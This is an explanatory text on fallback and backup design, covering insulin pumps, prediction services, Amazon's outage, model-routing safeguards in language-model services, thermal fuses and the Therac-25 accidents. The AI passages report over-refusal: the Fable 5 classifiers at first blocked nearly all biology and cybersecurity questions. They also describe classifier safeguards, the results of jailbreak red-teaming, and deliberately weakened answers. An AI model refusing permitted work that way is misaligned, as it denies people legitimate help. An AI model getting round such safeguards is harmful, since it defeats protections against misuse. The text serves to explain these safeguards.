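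### Preset doses in insulin pumps

In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and a controller adjusts the pump. If the readings stop, the controller cannot determine whether the patient needs more or less insulin. Most commercial controllers use conventional algorithms, but a learned one would need a backup for this failure too.

The usual backup is the basal rate, a steady background dose of insulin that the patient and clinic have set for each part of the day. Unlike the switched-off pump in Phan and colleagues' simulation, this backup keeps delivering insulin, but it can't respond to a meal or a run. Switching to it immediately can also restart insulin when the patient needs none, for example if the sensor fails after the controller has stopped the pump because glucose is falling.

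Medtronic's MiniMed 670G insulin pump switches to its backup in two stages. It first delivers insulin at a cautious fixed rate for up to 90 minutes, then leaves automatic mode and uses the preset rate. In a trial that Bergenstal and colleagues published in 2016, the system was in automatic mode for a median of 87% of the time. That leaves about three hours a day on other settings, so the backup is part of ordinary treatment.

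For pumps that take commands from a separate controller, the US Food and Drug Administration requires makers to keep treatment safe when the connection is interrupted, lost or restored. Its regulation gives this fallback, a return to a pre-programmed safe rate, as an example. Restoring the connection also needs care, because the controller has to account for the insulin that the pump delivered in the meantime.

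A preset dose can also go out of date. A growing teenager may need much more insulin than a year ago, but if the controller adapts well, the outdated preset can go unnoticed until the sensor fails. Clinics can avoid this by reviewing the preset rates even when automatic mode is working well.

### Backups for online predictions

An online prediction service, such as one that ranks a shop's products for each visitor, usually has a fraction of a second to answer. Its backups are cheap compared with a second controller, but each covers different failures:

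| Backup | Helps when | Does not help when |
|---|---|---|
| Last good version of the model | a new version is faulty | the input data are wrong or the servers are down |
| Stored answer from an earlier request | the model is slow or unreachable | the visitor is new or the situation has changed |
| Popularity ranking | nothing is known about the visitor | the list itself is out of date |
| Fixed default | everything else has failed | no single answer is acceptable for everyone |

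The two health apps used the first two of these. The Oralytics schedule was a stored answer, and MiWaves kept its last good version. The MiWaves algorithm once crashed in the middle of a daily update. It restarted with the parameters from before the crash, and the next day's update succeeded. This worked because the software marked an update as successful only once it was complete. Otherwise, it might have treated the half-finished version as the last good one.

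A service can try the four backups in order, but they add little protection if they share a weakness. For example, a stored answer and a popularity ranking in the same database both become unavailable if that database fails. A fixed default can be built into the program that requests the prediction, so it survives almost any failure of the prediction service.

The right default depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a shop's fraud model is down, one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and annoying a customer by holding a payment for review costs the shop $1. The expected loss from fraud is 10 cents on a $100 payment, which the shop should approve, and $10 on a $10,000 payment, which it should hold. The default may therefore need to be a simple rule based on the payment amount.

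### Amazon's case against fallback

Engineers at Amazon have argued that most backups of this kind do more harm than good. In AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, the Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson defines fallback as using a different mechanism to achieve the same result, and says that Amazon almost never uses it. In a 2019 post of the same title on his blog, A Nickel's Worth, he traces the article to a 2006 internal document called "Modes Considered Harmful".

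His main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds beside its products, and some pages listed 25 or more products. The speeds came from a supply chain database that could not handle so many requests, so engineers gave each web server a cache of recent answers and wrote a fallback that queried the database directly if the cache failed.

The fallback worked for months, until the caches all failed at about the same time. Every web server then queried the database, which locked up. The servers were stuck waiting for it, so the whole website went down. Amazon's warehouses depended on the same database, and they stopped worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages with no shipping speeds.

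A hypothetical example shows why nobody noticed the danger earlier. Suppose 100 web servers together look up 25,000 shipping speeds a second, and their caches answer 98% of these requests. The database receives the other 500 and can handle 2,000. If one cache fails, the database receives 245 more requests a second, for a total of 745, so a test on one server would show the fallback working. It still works with six failed caches, but a seventh raises the load to 2,215. If all 100 fail, the database receives more than twelve times what it can handle.

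Gabrielson draws several objections to backups from this case. Engineers can rarely reproduce the conditions of a real outage in a test, especially when many machines have to fail together. A bug in the backup may go unnoticed for years, by which time the people who wrote it have forgotten how the code works. The backup also starts when the rest of the system is already in trouble, and may add to the load. He also asks why anyone should trust a backup in an emergency if it isn't good enough for everyday use. The caches would have been unnecessary if the database could have served every request reliably.

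This last objection is weaker against backups for learned models. The rules in Luo and colleagues' buildings had already been in everyday use and worked well enough. The learned controller was preferable because it saved about a tenth of the energy, not because the rules were distrusted. The objections about testing and load still apply fully, however, as the backlog at Waymo's remote centre showed.

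The outage is also a poor argument against simple defaults, because leaving the shipping speed blank would have added no load and kept the site open. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends letting a system keep running with reduced function when a part fails. Its *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* suggests, for example, reading from copies of a database and queuing new orders until the main database returns. Unlike the fallback in the outage, these measures do not send the full load to a component that has never carried it.

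### Keeping a backup in working order

Gabrielson first recommends improving the main path instead. A more reliable database may prevent more failures than code for switching between two weaker ones. Gabrielson also recommends sending data ahead of time. Amazon's cloud computers receive security credentials in advance that remain valid for many hours, so a short failure in the delivery system does no harm. The 70-day schedules in Oralytics use the same idea.

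Making the main path more reliable protects a prediction service against crashes better than against wrong answers. Spare server capacity, for example, does not help a model judge dark images. If retraining cannot fix the failure, the service needs a backup that it uses regularly.

Gabrielson recommends running the normal and backup code continuously and sometimes using the backup's answer even when both are available. He no longer calls this arrangement fallback. Continuous use also keeps the load steady, a pattern Amazon calls "constant work". All Things Distributed's *Standing on the shoulders of giants* (2023) credits the pattern to the engineer Colm MacCárthaigh.

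With learned models, sending some ordinary inputs to the backup to test it adds errors, because the backup is usually less accurate. In the earlier example with dark images, the primary erred on 1% of ordinary inputs and the backup on 5%. Sending a random 2% of ordinary inputs to the backup would therefore cause about 8 extra errors per 10,000. This small increase is worth accepting to confirm that the backup still works, provided no single error is serious. Where an error could injure someone, the system can instead run the backup on every input without using its answers, which adds only computing time.

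Sending the backup a small share of the traffic tests whether it gives sensible answers, but not whether it can handle the full load. The database in Amazon's outage passed the first test every day. Engineers need to test the backup under full load separately, or run it on every request from the start.

One of Gabrielson's alternatives to fallback is for an online service to return an error and let the program that called it try again later. Physical processes have no equivalent. Heat continues to build up while a cooling plant's controller is down, and an insulin pump has to deliver some dose, even if the dose is zero. Physical cut-outs can stop a machine before it damages itself, but they don't keep a building cool or a patient treated. Gabrielson accepts that some backups are unavoidable, such as airport staff writing flights on whiteboards when the display boards fail, however badly that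 works. Where a system cannot do without fallback, he advises using it as often as possible.

A cooling plant can run its backup rules regularly and lose little of the saving from a learned controller. If the controller saves 13%, running the rules one day in 20 lowers the average saving to about 12.4%. The operators would learn whether the rules still suit the equipment and whether the handover is smooth. They should include some hot days, because rules that provide enough cooling in April may not do so in a heat wave.

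## Language model services that hand requests to a less capable model

Some language model services let an older or weaker model answer certain requests, such as questions about breaking into a network or altering a virus. Their newest and most competent model might give an excellent answer, which the person asking might use to do serious harm. This differs from the backups described so far, which take over because the primary model would do the job badly.

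The rule for comparing losses still applies, but the loss from using the primary now includes the harm that a correct answer could do. The backup has to be less able to help with the dangerous task, yet useful enough for the many people whose requests are harmless. It doesn't have to be simple or free of the primary's mistakes. Dangerous requests are also harder to detect than dark images, because some people deliberately word them to look innocent.

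### How Claude Fable 5 hands over a request

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as its most capable model for general use. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5, but at launch only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable's backup was Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model. In Anthropic's own apps, a handover has four steps:

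1. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check each request for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model).
2. If a classifier fires, it stops Fable from answering, either before the first word or partway through.
3. Opus 4.8 answers the request in the same conversation.
4. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.

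The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a handover. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds that the conversation then stays with the backup until the user selects Fable again. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead.

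At launch, Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied with the type of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares language models, recorded fallbacks on 2% of the tasks in its test of practical office work and on 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Biologists would have been switched to the backup model far more often, because Anthropic had set Fable to hand over most requests about biology and chemistry.

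Anthropic tested the cybersecurity classifiers with Fable set to refuse flagged requests instead of handing them to Opus 4.8. Fable made no progress on the test tasks, but nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. In a separate programme that paid outsiders to attack the safeguards, more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats them in general. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a brief first test. These results cover only the classifiers that trigger the handover. The safety of the whole arrangement also depends on how much Opus 4.8, with its own safeguards, would help with the requests it receives.

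### What a developer has to set up

Other companies build products on Fable through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. A flagged request sent this way is handed to the less capable model only if the developer has asked for that. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the request otherwise returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". If the classifier flags the request before the model writes its first word, the response contains no answer. A product that checks only for error codes will treat this as a success and may show its user a blank page, much as Oralytics once sent patients blank schedules.

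The developer can set a fallback in the request to get an answer from a backup automatically. The developer can either let Anthropic choose the backup according to the category or list up to three models for the API to try in order. In either case, the response includes the name of the model that answered.

The fallback setting is easy to miss. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that no switch turns it on for a whole account. A product's retry button may build its own request and leave the setting out. If several AI agents work in one session, each agent's requests need the setting, and only the agent that receives a refusal moves to the backup.

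Leaving the choice to developers makes practical sense. They may have tested their product with only certain models, and a backup on their list has to support every feature the request uses. The second attempt also costs money. At launch, Fable cost $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), and Opus 4.8 cost half that. Moving a conversation of 100,000 tokens to Opus would normally cost about 63 cents, including a surcharge for storing the text for reuse. If Fable has already stored the conversation, Anthropic charges as though Opus had stored it too, which lowers the cost to 5 cents.

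After a handover, the API usually sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the backup for about an hour, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and would probably trigger Fable's classifiers again at every turn. If the backup is overloaded or the developer has used up their quota for it, the API returns the refusal instead. Anthropic therefore advises developers to reserve enough backup capacity for the refusals they expect. Waymo's remote centre lacked this kind of planning during the power cut.

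### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable also launched with a safeguard that gave users no notice and used no backup model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traces it to a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. If a request concerned developing leading AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, Fable still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less effective. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

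Criticism began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else, so the technology would still advance and power would become more concentrated.

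Anthropic apologised the day after the launch. It told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week on. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's longer explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower range of requests, which had allowed Anthropic to release the model quickly with very few false alarms. The company also warned Goldman that users might now see more false alarms.

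This trade-off is plausible, but hidden false alarms do more damage than visible ones. Someone who sees a notice can report the mistake or use another model, while someone who unknowingly receives a deliberately weakened answer may build on it for days. Outsiders also couldn't check the 0.03% estimate, because the people affected didn't know they were. Willison, a software developer, welcomed the change but thought it would have been much better to drop this category of restrictions altogether. Howard's objection also remains, because researchers who see the notice are still restricted.

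### False alarms and the case for broad classifiers

People also complained about the visible safeguards, mostly over how they handled harmless requests. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, mocked a model that would turn away people working on cancer. He argued that concentrating such capabilities in a few hands slows science. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

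Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company at first blocked almost all biology requests, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. The wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic parts of snake venom. People who want to do harm can present their work as research of this kind. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone.

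The rule for comparing losses supports a sensitive trigger if misuse would be bad enough. Suppose that helping one attacker does a million times as much harm as sending one honest user to the backup, and that the backup would give the attacker no help. The rule then favors handing over any request with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being an attack, even though nearly all the alarms will be false. But nobody has measured this ratio, and the critics implicitly put it lower because they count delayed medical research as a serious loss. Any help that Opus 4.8 would give an attacker also weakens the case for handing over.

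Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August 2026. It consulted experts, rewrote the rules for which content is off limits, produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now mostly stay with Fable. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a backup model, and Anthropic says Fable is not yet usable for professional drug development.

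The size of the reduction suggests the critics were right about the number of unnecessary handovers. But Anthropic may not have been able to avoid them in June, since the new classifier took weeks to develop. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally flags dangerous content, but its announcement doesn't include a rate of missed detections, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from a more accurate classifier and how much from a higher tolerance for risk.

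Anthropic also runs verification programmes in which life scientists and security professionals can apply for looser safeguards. An applicant's identity and employer provide information about intent that may be missing from the wording of a request.

### Rules for newer models

The August announcement named a newer model, Claude Opus 5, as Fable's backup for biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that it beat Fable 5's best result on a test of operating a computer, at just over a third of the cost. In September, Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5 at 63 and Fable 5 at 62 on its general index. Opus 5 qualifies as a backup because Anthropic considers it less capable of the long biological research tasks that could create significant risk. If the classifier flags a harmless question, the user may therefore lose very little.

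Opus 5 has restrictions of its own, and so does its successor, Opus 5.5. Combining the Fable help page with Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives these rules for the company's apps in autumn 2026:

| Flagged request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both good and harmful uses | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | no fallback |
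| Development of leading language models | an Opus model | Opus 5 | no fallback |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | an Opus model | blocked | blocked |

The biology row lists no fallback for Opus 5, but Opus 5 still does not answer every request, because its safeguards are similar to those of Opus 4.8. A model can thus be the backup in one subject and the primary in another. A second model is of little use for a request to reveal a model's private reasoning, and the API has no recommended backup for such requests, even when a developer sends them to Fable.

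*Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage cybersecurity check on Opus 5. On every request, a probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the request and the answer. The second model can cancel a false alarm but can't correct a missed detection, because it receives only the requests the probe flags. The article reports that Opus 5 falls back less often than Fable 5, but not how much of the difference is due to this design.

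### Benchmark scores "with fallback"

If a service sometimes answers with another model, a test of the service measures both. Suppose the backup answers a share r of the questions. If the primary is right on a fraction A of its questions and the backup on a fraction B of the others, the score is

score = (1 − r)A + rB

Anthropic can change this score without changing Fable, by adjusting the classifiers or choosing another backup.

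The fallback had a large effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Vals AI in which Fable with its fallback scored 93.18% and ranked second. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, in 94th place. The difference of 37.62 percentage points comes from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, which were about two fifths of the correct answers behind the higher score. Neither score measures Fable's own accuracy, because the higher one includes Opus's answers and the lower one counts questions that Fable never answered as mistakes. Across Vals AI's main index, the two scoring methods gave similar results, 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures.

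Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, separates the tasks that Fable completed alone from those where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. The pass rate was 22.8% on the first group, 17.6% on the second and 22.0% overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% overall and 23.8% of the tasks that Fable completed alone, so its lead was smaller on those tasks. These figures don't quite fit the reported refusal rate for Fable of about 35%, which would give an overall pass rate of about 21%. Agents' Last Exam may have counted refusals and handovers differently.

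The combined score applies to developers who have set up the fallback, and the score that counts refusals as failures applies to those who have not. The fairest way to compare Fable's own ability with a rival's is to score both on only the tasks that Fable completed alone, though even this comparison leaves out the subjects that the classifiers cover.

Evaluators can make these comparisons only if they record which model answered. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, noted the switch in a separate log entry at the time, so testers had to search for it. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the institute's testing software Inspect, warns that a refusal without a backup typically scores zero and looks the same as a genuine failure. Inspect can record which model gave each answer or report an error whenever a model refuses.

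Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its index tasks for Fable 5 in June. For Fable 5.1 in September, it reported that backups produced about 4% of the output tokens. The fallback rate may have fallen, but a share of tasks can't be compared directly with a share of output tokens.

### OpenAI's routing of cybersecurity requests

OpenAI used a similar fallback four months before Fable's launch. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls this a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers checked for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an earlier, less capable model.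 OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

At first, OpenAI applied many of these checks to whole accounts, and affected users could regain the newer model by verifying their identity. Checking whole accounts helps when single requests are ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing the code or planning to attack it. A pattern of requests over several days reveals more about the user's intent. But one false alarm can then affect a user's unrelated work, and OpenAI said it planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases.

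Users were told late in this case too. API logs showed which model had answered, but at first only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed a message, and the company promised to add it to its other products within days. In a forum thread, *Ask HN* (2026), a paying user complained on 12 February of being silently switched, having noticed slower and different answers and then found GPT-5.2 in the logs. One complaint is not evidence of how often this happened, but it does show that a notice in a log is easy to overlook.

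OpenAI has since relied less on automatic routing. For its GPT-5.6 models, it describes an additional safety check that delays the answer. The user can wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model, and OpenAI says this control will not silently switch models. For OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity models, *Cybersecurity checks* describes errors and temporary loss of access instead of a backup model.

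OpenAI also trained its primary model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Codex users may have to review a flagged action, while a task running through the API stops. Stopping a task gives an attacker less help than passing it to a backup model would, but a false alarm then disrupts an honest user's work more, especially hours into a long task.

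### The broken router at GPT-5's launch

GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, also switched between models, but it did so to match the effort to the question. According to VentureBeat, a router assigned each prompt to one of four variants, with an optional "thinking" mode for harder problems. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "autoswitcher" had been out of service for part of the previous day, and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. In the same statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), he promised to make it clearer which model was answering and easier to turn on thinking manually.

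Altman did not explain what had broken, but the symptoms suggest that difficult questions went to variants too weak for them. The stronger variants may have been working normally. Users still received answers, so a check for missing responses would not have detected the fault.

In this case a broken trigger only made answers worse. If a safety classifier stopped working and the service sent every request to the primary model by default, dangerous requests would reach it too. The safer default is to use the backup or refuse requests until the classifier works again. OpenAI's API documentation similarly advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to have the software block any action whose review is unavailable.

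### Switching models during an outage

A service may also switch models because one has stopped responding. On 20 July 2026, GitHub, a platform for software developers, reported that the provider of GPT-5.3-Codex was returning intermittent errors (GitHub, 2026). GitHub automatically rerouted traffic to reduce the impact and suggested that users select another model. In such cases, an ordinary health check triggers the switch, regardless of what the request contains. The backup has to be running, but it can be as capable as the primary model or more capable.

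Anthropic's fallback setting activates only when a classifier refuses a request, so it does not cover outages. The API returns overload and server errors to the developer unchanged. In 2026, Anthropic temporarily suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A product that relied on the fallback setting alone would have had no backup for Fable during the suspension.

Developers therefore need separate code for outages, preferably code that switches to a model on other servers or from another company. Gabrielson's warning about load applies if many products switch to the same alternative at once. A second provider helps less with wrong answers than with outages, because language models make many of the same errors. Instructions written for one model may also work less well with another, which is one more reason to use the alternative regularly.

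## Thermal fuses, interlocks and other hardware limits

A router or classifier can fail like any other software, and if it does, a language model service usually has only more software to fall back on. The toaster's thermal fuse instead breaks the circuit when a piece of material melts.

### How a thermal fuse works

In one common thermal fuse design, a non-conductive pellet holds spring-loaded contacts together. When the pellet melts, one spring relaxes and another pushes the contact away from its wire. In the other common design, the current flows through a piece of metal alloy, often containing tin or bismuth, that melts and breaks the circuit. In both designs, the circuit stays open after the fuse cools. The International Electrotechnical Commission sets the requirements for these fuses in *Thermal-links* (IEC 60691, 2023), which it amended in 2024.

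An ordinary electrical fuse melts when too much current flows through it. It protects against a short circuit, but it would not stop a toaster whose relay has stuck shut, because the heater still draws its usual current.

A thermal switch opens when it is hot and closes again when it has cooled. Many use a strip or disc of two metals that bends as it warms because the metals expand by different amounts. Such a switch suits a temporary problem that the user can correct, such as a hand over the air intake of a hairdryer. If the problem persists, the appliance overheats again each time the switch closes. A switch with a reset button stays open until someone presses the button, which is better where an unexpected restart could injure a person clearing a jammed motor. A one-time fuse is right when overheating means something has broken.

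A learned controller can overheat a toaster even when nothing has broken. If the model picks a toasting time that is far too long, a one-time fuse permanently disables a working appliance. A better arrangement might be a thermal switch with a reset button to handle bad predictions, and a thermal fuse that opens at a higher temperature in case the switch fails.

### Reading the ratings

IEC 60691 defines three temperatures for each fuse:

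- The rated functioning temperature, Tf, is the temperature at which the fuse opens while carrying almost no current (at most 10 milliamps).
- The holding temperature, Th, is the highest surrounding temperature at which the fuse stays closed for a specified time while carrying its rated current.
- The maximum temperature limit, Tm, is the highest temperature that an open fuse can withstand for a given time without damage to its mechanical or electrical properties.

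Therm-O-Disc's catalogue *MICROTEMP Thermal Fuses* lists a fuse with a rated opening temperature (Tf) of 240 °C, a holding temperature (Th) of 200 °C and a maximum temperature limit (Tm) of 450 °C. It opens between 235 °C and 240 °C, at least when it heats up slowly.

The functioning temperature applies only at a tiny current, because a larger one warms the fuse from inside. A 900-watt toaster draws about 3.9 amps at 230 volts and 7.5 amps at 120 volts. Heating rises with the square of the current, so in the 120-volt toaster the same fuse warms itself 3.7 times as much and opens in slightly cooler surroundings. Both currents are well within the fuse's 10-amp rating. Another manufacturer, SCHOTT, rates its pellet fuses at 6 to 15 amps.

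A fuse may not withstand its holding temperature indefinitely. Therm-O-Disc defines this temperature over at least 168 hours, which equals 3,360 three-minute toasting cycles, or a little over two years at four cycles a day. Therm-O-Disc (2016) tested a 257 °C fuse for longer, 1,000 hours at 220 °C, and IEC has an optional rating that covers 100 weeks. The conversion to toasting cycles is rough because fuses in real toasters are cold most of the time, but it shows why a designer should keep the fuse well below its holding temperature in normal use.

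Testing whether a particular fuse will open uses it up, so IEC 60691 relies on samples. Its tests, which include weeks of ageing, use 33 specimens in groups of three, with 15 spares. Any estimate of the chance that a fuse fails when needed also has to come from such samples. A good fuse can also fail because of how it was installed. Thermodisc, which makes the 240 °C fuse, warns that it may not open if its case has been distorted, its seal cracked or exposed to cleaning solvents, or its leads compressed.

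### A toaster that keeps heating

Suppose a toaster's heater stays on at 900 watts and the parts it warms have a heat capacity of 400 joules per kelvin. If no heat escapes, the temperature rises by

900 / 400 = 2.25 K per second

Starting at 20 °C, the toaster passes 240 °C after 98 seconds. A 240 °C fuse opens later, because heat takes time to reach the pellet. If the fuse lags by 10 seconds, it is 10 s × 2.25 K/s = 22.5 K cooler than its surroundings. It opens after 108 seconds, when the surroundings have reached 262.5 °C.

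The same calculation for four fuses from Therm-O-Disc's catalogue gives these results:

| Rated functioning temperature | Holding temperature | Maximum temperature limit | Surroundings when the fuse opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 °C | 177 °C | 210 °C | 214.5 °C |
| 216 °C | 200 °C | 450 °C | 238.5 °C |
| 240 °C | 200 °C | 450 °C | 262.5 °C |
| 257 °C | 220 °C | 470 °C | 279.5 °C |

The 192 °C fuse would open earliest, but it is a poor choice. After it opens, its surroundings, which are already above its 210 °C limit, keep heating it, and the manufacturer doesn't guarantee that it stays open above that limit. Its holding temperature may also be too low. If one toasting cycle brings the fuse to 160 °C and a second cycle straight afterwards brings it to 180 °C, the fuse could eventually open during normal use. This unnecessary shutdown, called a nuisance trip, would make the toaster useless.

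The 216 °C fuse opens about 11 seconds sooner than the 240 °C fuse and has the same holding temperature, so on these figures the designer gives up nothing by choosing it.

Placement can matter more than the rating. Suppose the designer mounts the 240 °C fuse on an outer wall, where the temperature rises half as fast as around the heater. The fuse opens when the wall reaches about 251 °C, but by then the space around the heater has reached about 480 °C. A fuse close to the heater would open far earlier, but it would get hotter in normal use and might need a higher rating. According to IEC 60691, adequate protection depends largely on how the fuse is mounted.

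Real toasters lose heat to the room. If half the power escapes, the temperature rises half as fast and the fuse is only about 11 K behind, so ignoring losses overstates the delay. But losses can make the temperature level off before the fuse opens. If the fuse levels off at 205 °C, the toaster could stay on for hours and char the bread. Designers can test for this by forcing the heater to stay on and recording the temperatures inside.

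### The Therac-25 accidents

Replacing hardware limits with software can be deadly. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine massively overdosed six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. The machine used no machine learning, but its safety depended on its software being right, just as the safety of a product with a learned model and no independent limit depends on the model being right.

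Before AECL, a Canadian state-owned company, made the Therac-25, it built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 with a French partner, CGR. Those earlier machines had a computer for convenience but could work without it. They also kept their hardware interlocks, mechanisms that prevent an action unless a required condition holds. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and decided not to duplicate all the interlocks from the earlier machines.

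The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment, and a filter then absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam: scanning magnets to spread the electrons, the target and filter for X-rays, or a mirror for lining up the patient with ordinary light. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

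Radiation therapy machines like the Therac-25 traditionally had electromechanical interlocks to ensure that the turntable was in the correct position. In the Therac-25, three small switches instead sent the position to the computer, which controlled whether the beam could turn on. The switches were hardware, but they protected the patient only if the software used their signals correctly.

A typical single treatment dose was about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Leveson and Turner give these estimates and outcomes for the six patients:

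| Date and clinic | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | severe hip injury; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | unknown, but lower than in 1987 | skin ulcer and tissue damage; survived |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | paralysis; died of the overdose after five months |
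| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | 25,000 in a later simulation | died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | died in April of related complications |

The exact doses are uncertain, because different clinics measured very different amounts when they reproduced the fault.

### Two software faults

In both Tyler accidents, the operator, who was experienced, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, then quickly moved the cursor back and changed the entry to "e" for electron. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error it missed changes made during most of that time. One part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

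The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had requested. The first Tyler patient seemed to have received too little radiation, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The beam was too intense for the radiation detectors, which caused them to give a low reading. A trigger that relies on such a reading fails in the condition it is meant to detect.

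AECL's engineers could not reproduce the first accident, and the clinic put the machine back into use. After the second accident, the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the malfunction at will. AECL reproduced it only after Hager explained how fast the operator had to type.

The second Yakima overdose, in 1987, came from another fault. While the machine waited for treatment to begin, the software repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable only if the result was not zero. The counter could hold no number above 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command just as the counter returned to zero, and the beam came on with the alignment mirror in its path.

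Leveson and Turner could not establish which faults caused the first three accidents. The Hamilton overdose resembled the last accident, but AECL had attributed it to a turntable switch after inconclusive tests. The company redesigned how the machine handled switch signals and claimed this made it at least 100,000 times safer. A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent sensor for the turntable's position, and Canadian regulators also requested an independent interlock. AECL did not install one then, and four more patients later received overdoses.

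### The same fault in the older machine

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, looked for the same problem in his Therac-20, which shared some software with the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20's fuses and circuit breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it, then stopped tripping for months. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing the treatment settings triggered the same fault as at Tyler. But on the Therac-20, independent circuits prevented the beam from turning on, so no patient was exposed.

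This comparison is unusually good evidence for hardware limits because both machines had the same software fault, although it is not a controlled experiment, since they differed in other ways. It also shows that an effective protection can let a fault go unnoticed. The blown fuses had seemed only a nuisance since the centre acquired the machine, and nobody had traced them to the software. Companies should investigate repeated trips even when no harm follows, especially before they reuse the software in a machine with fewer protections.

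AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 excluded programming errors. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in a hundred billion, without justifying the number. After the last accident, the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation, and asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop routine treatments until the company had corrected the machine.

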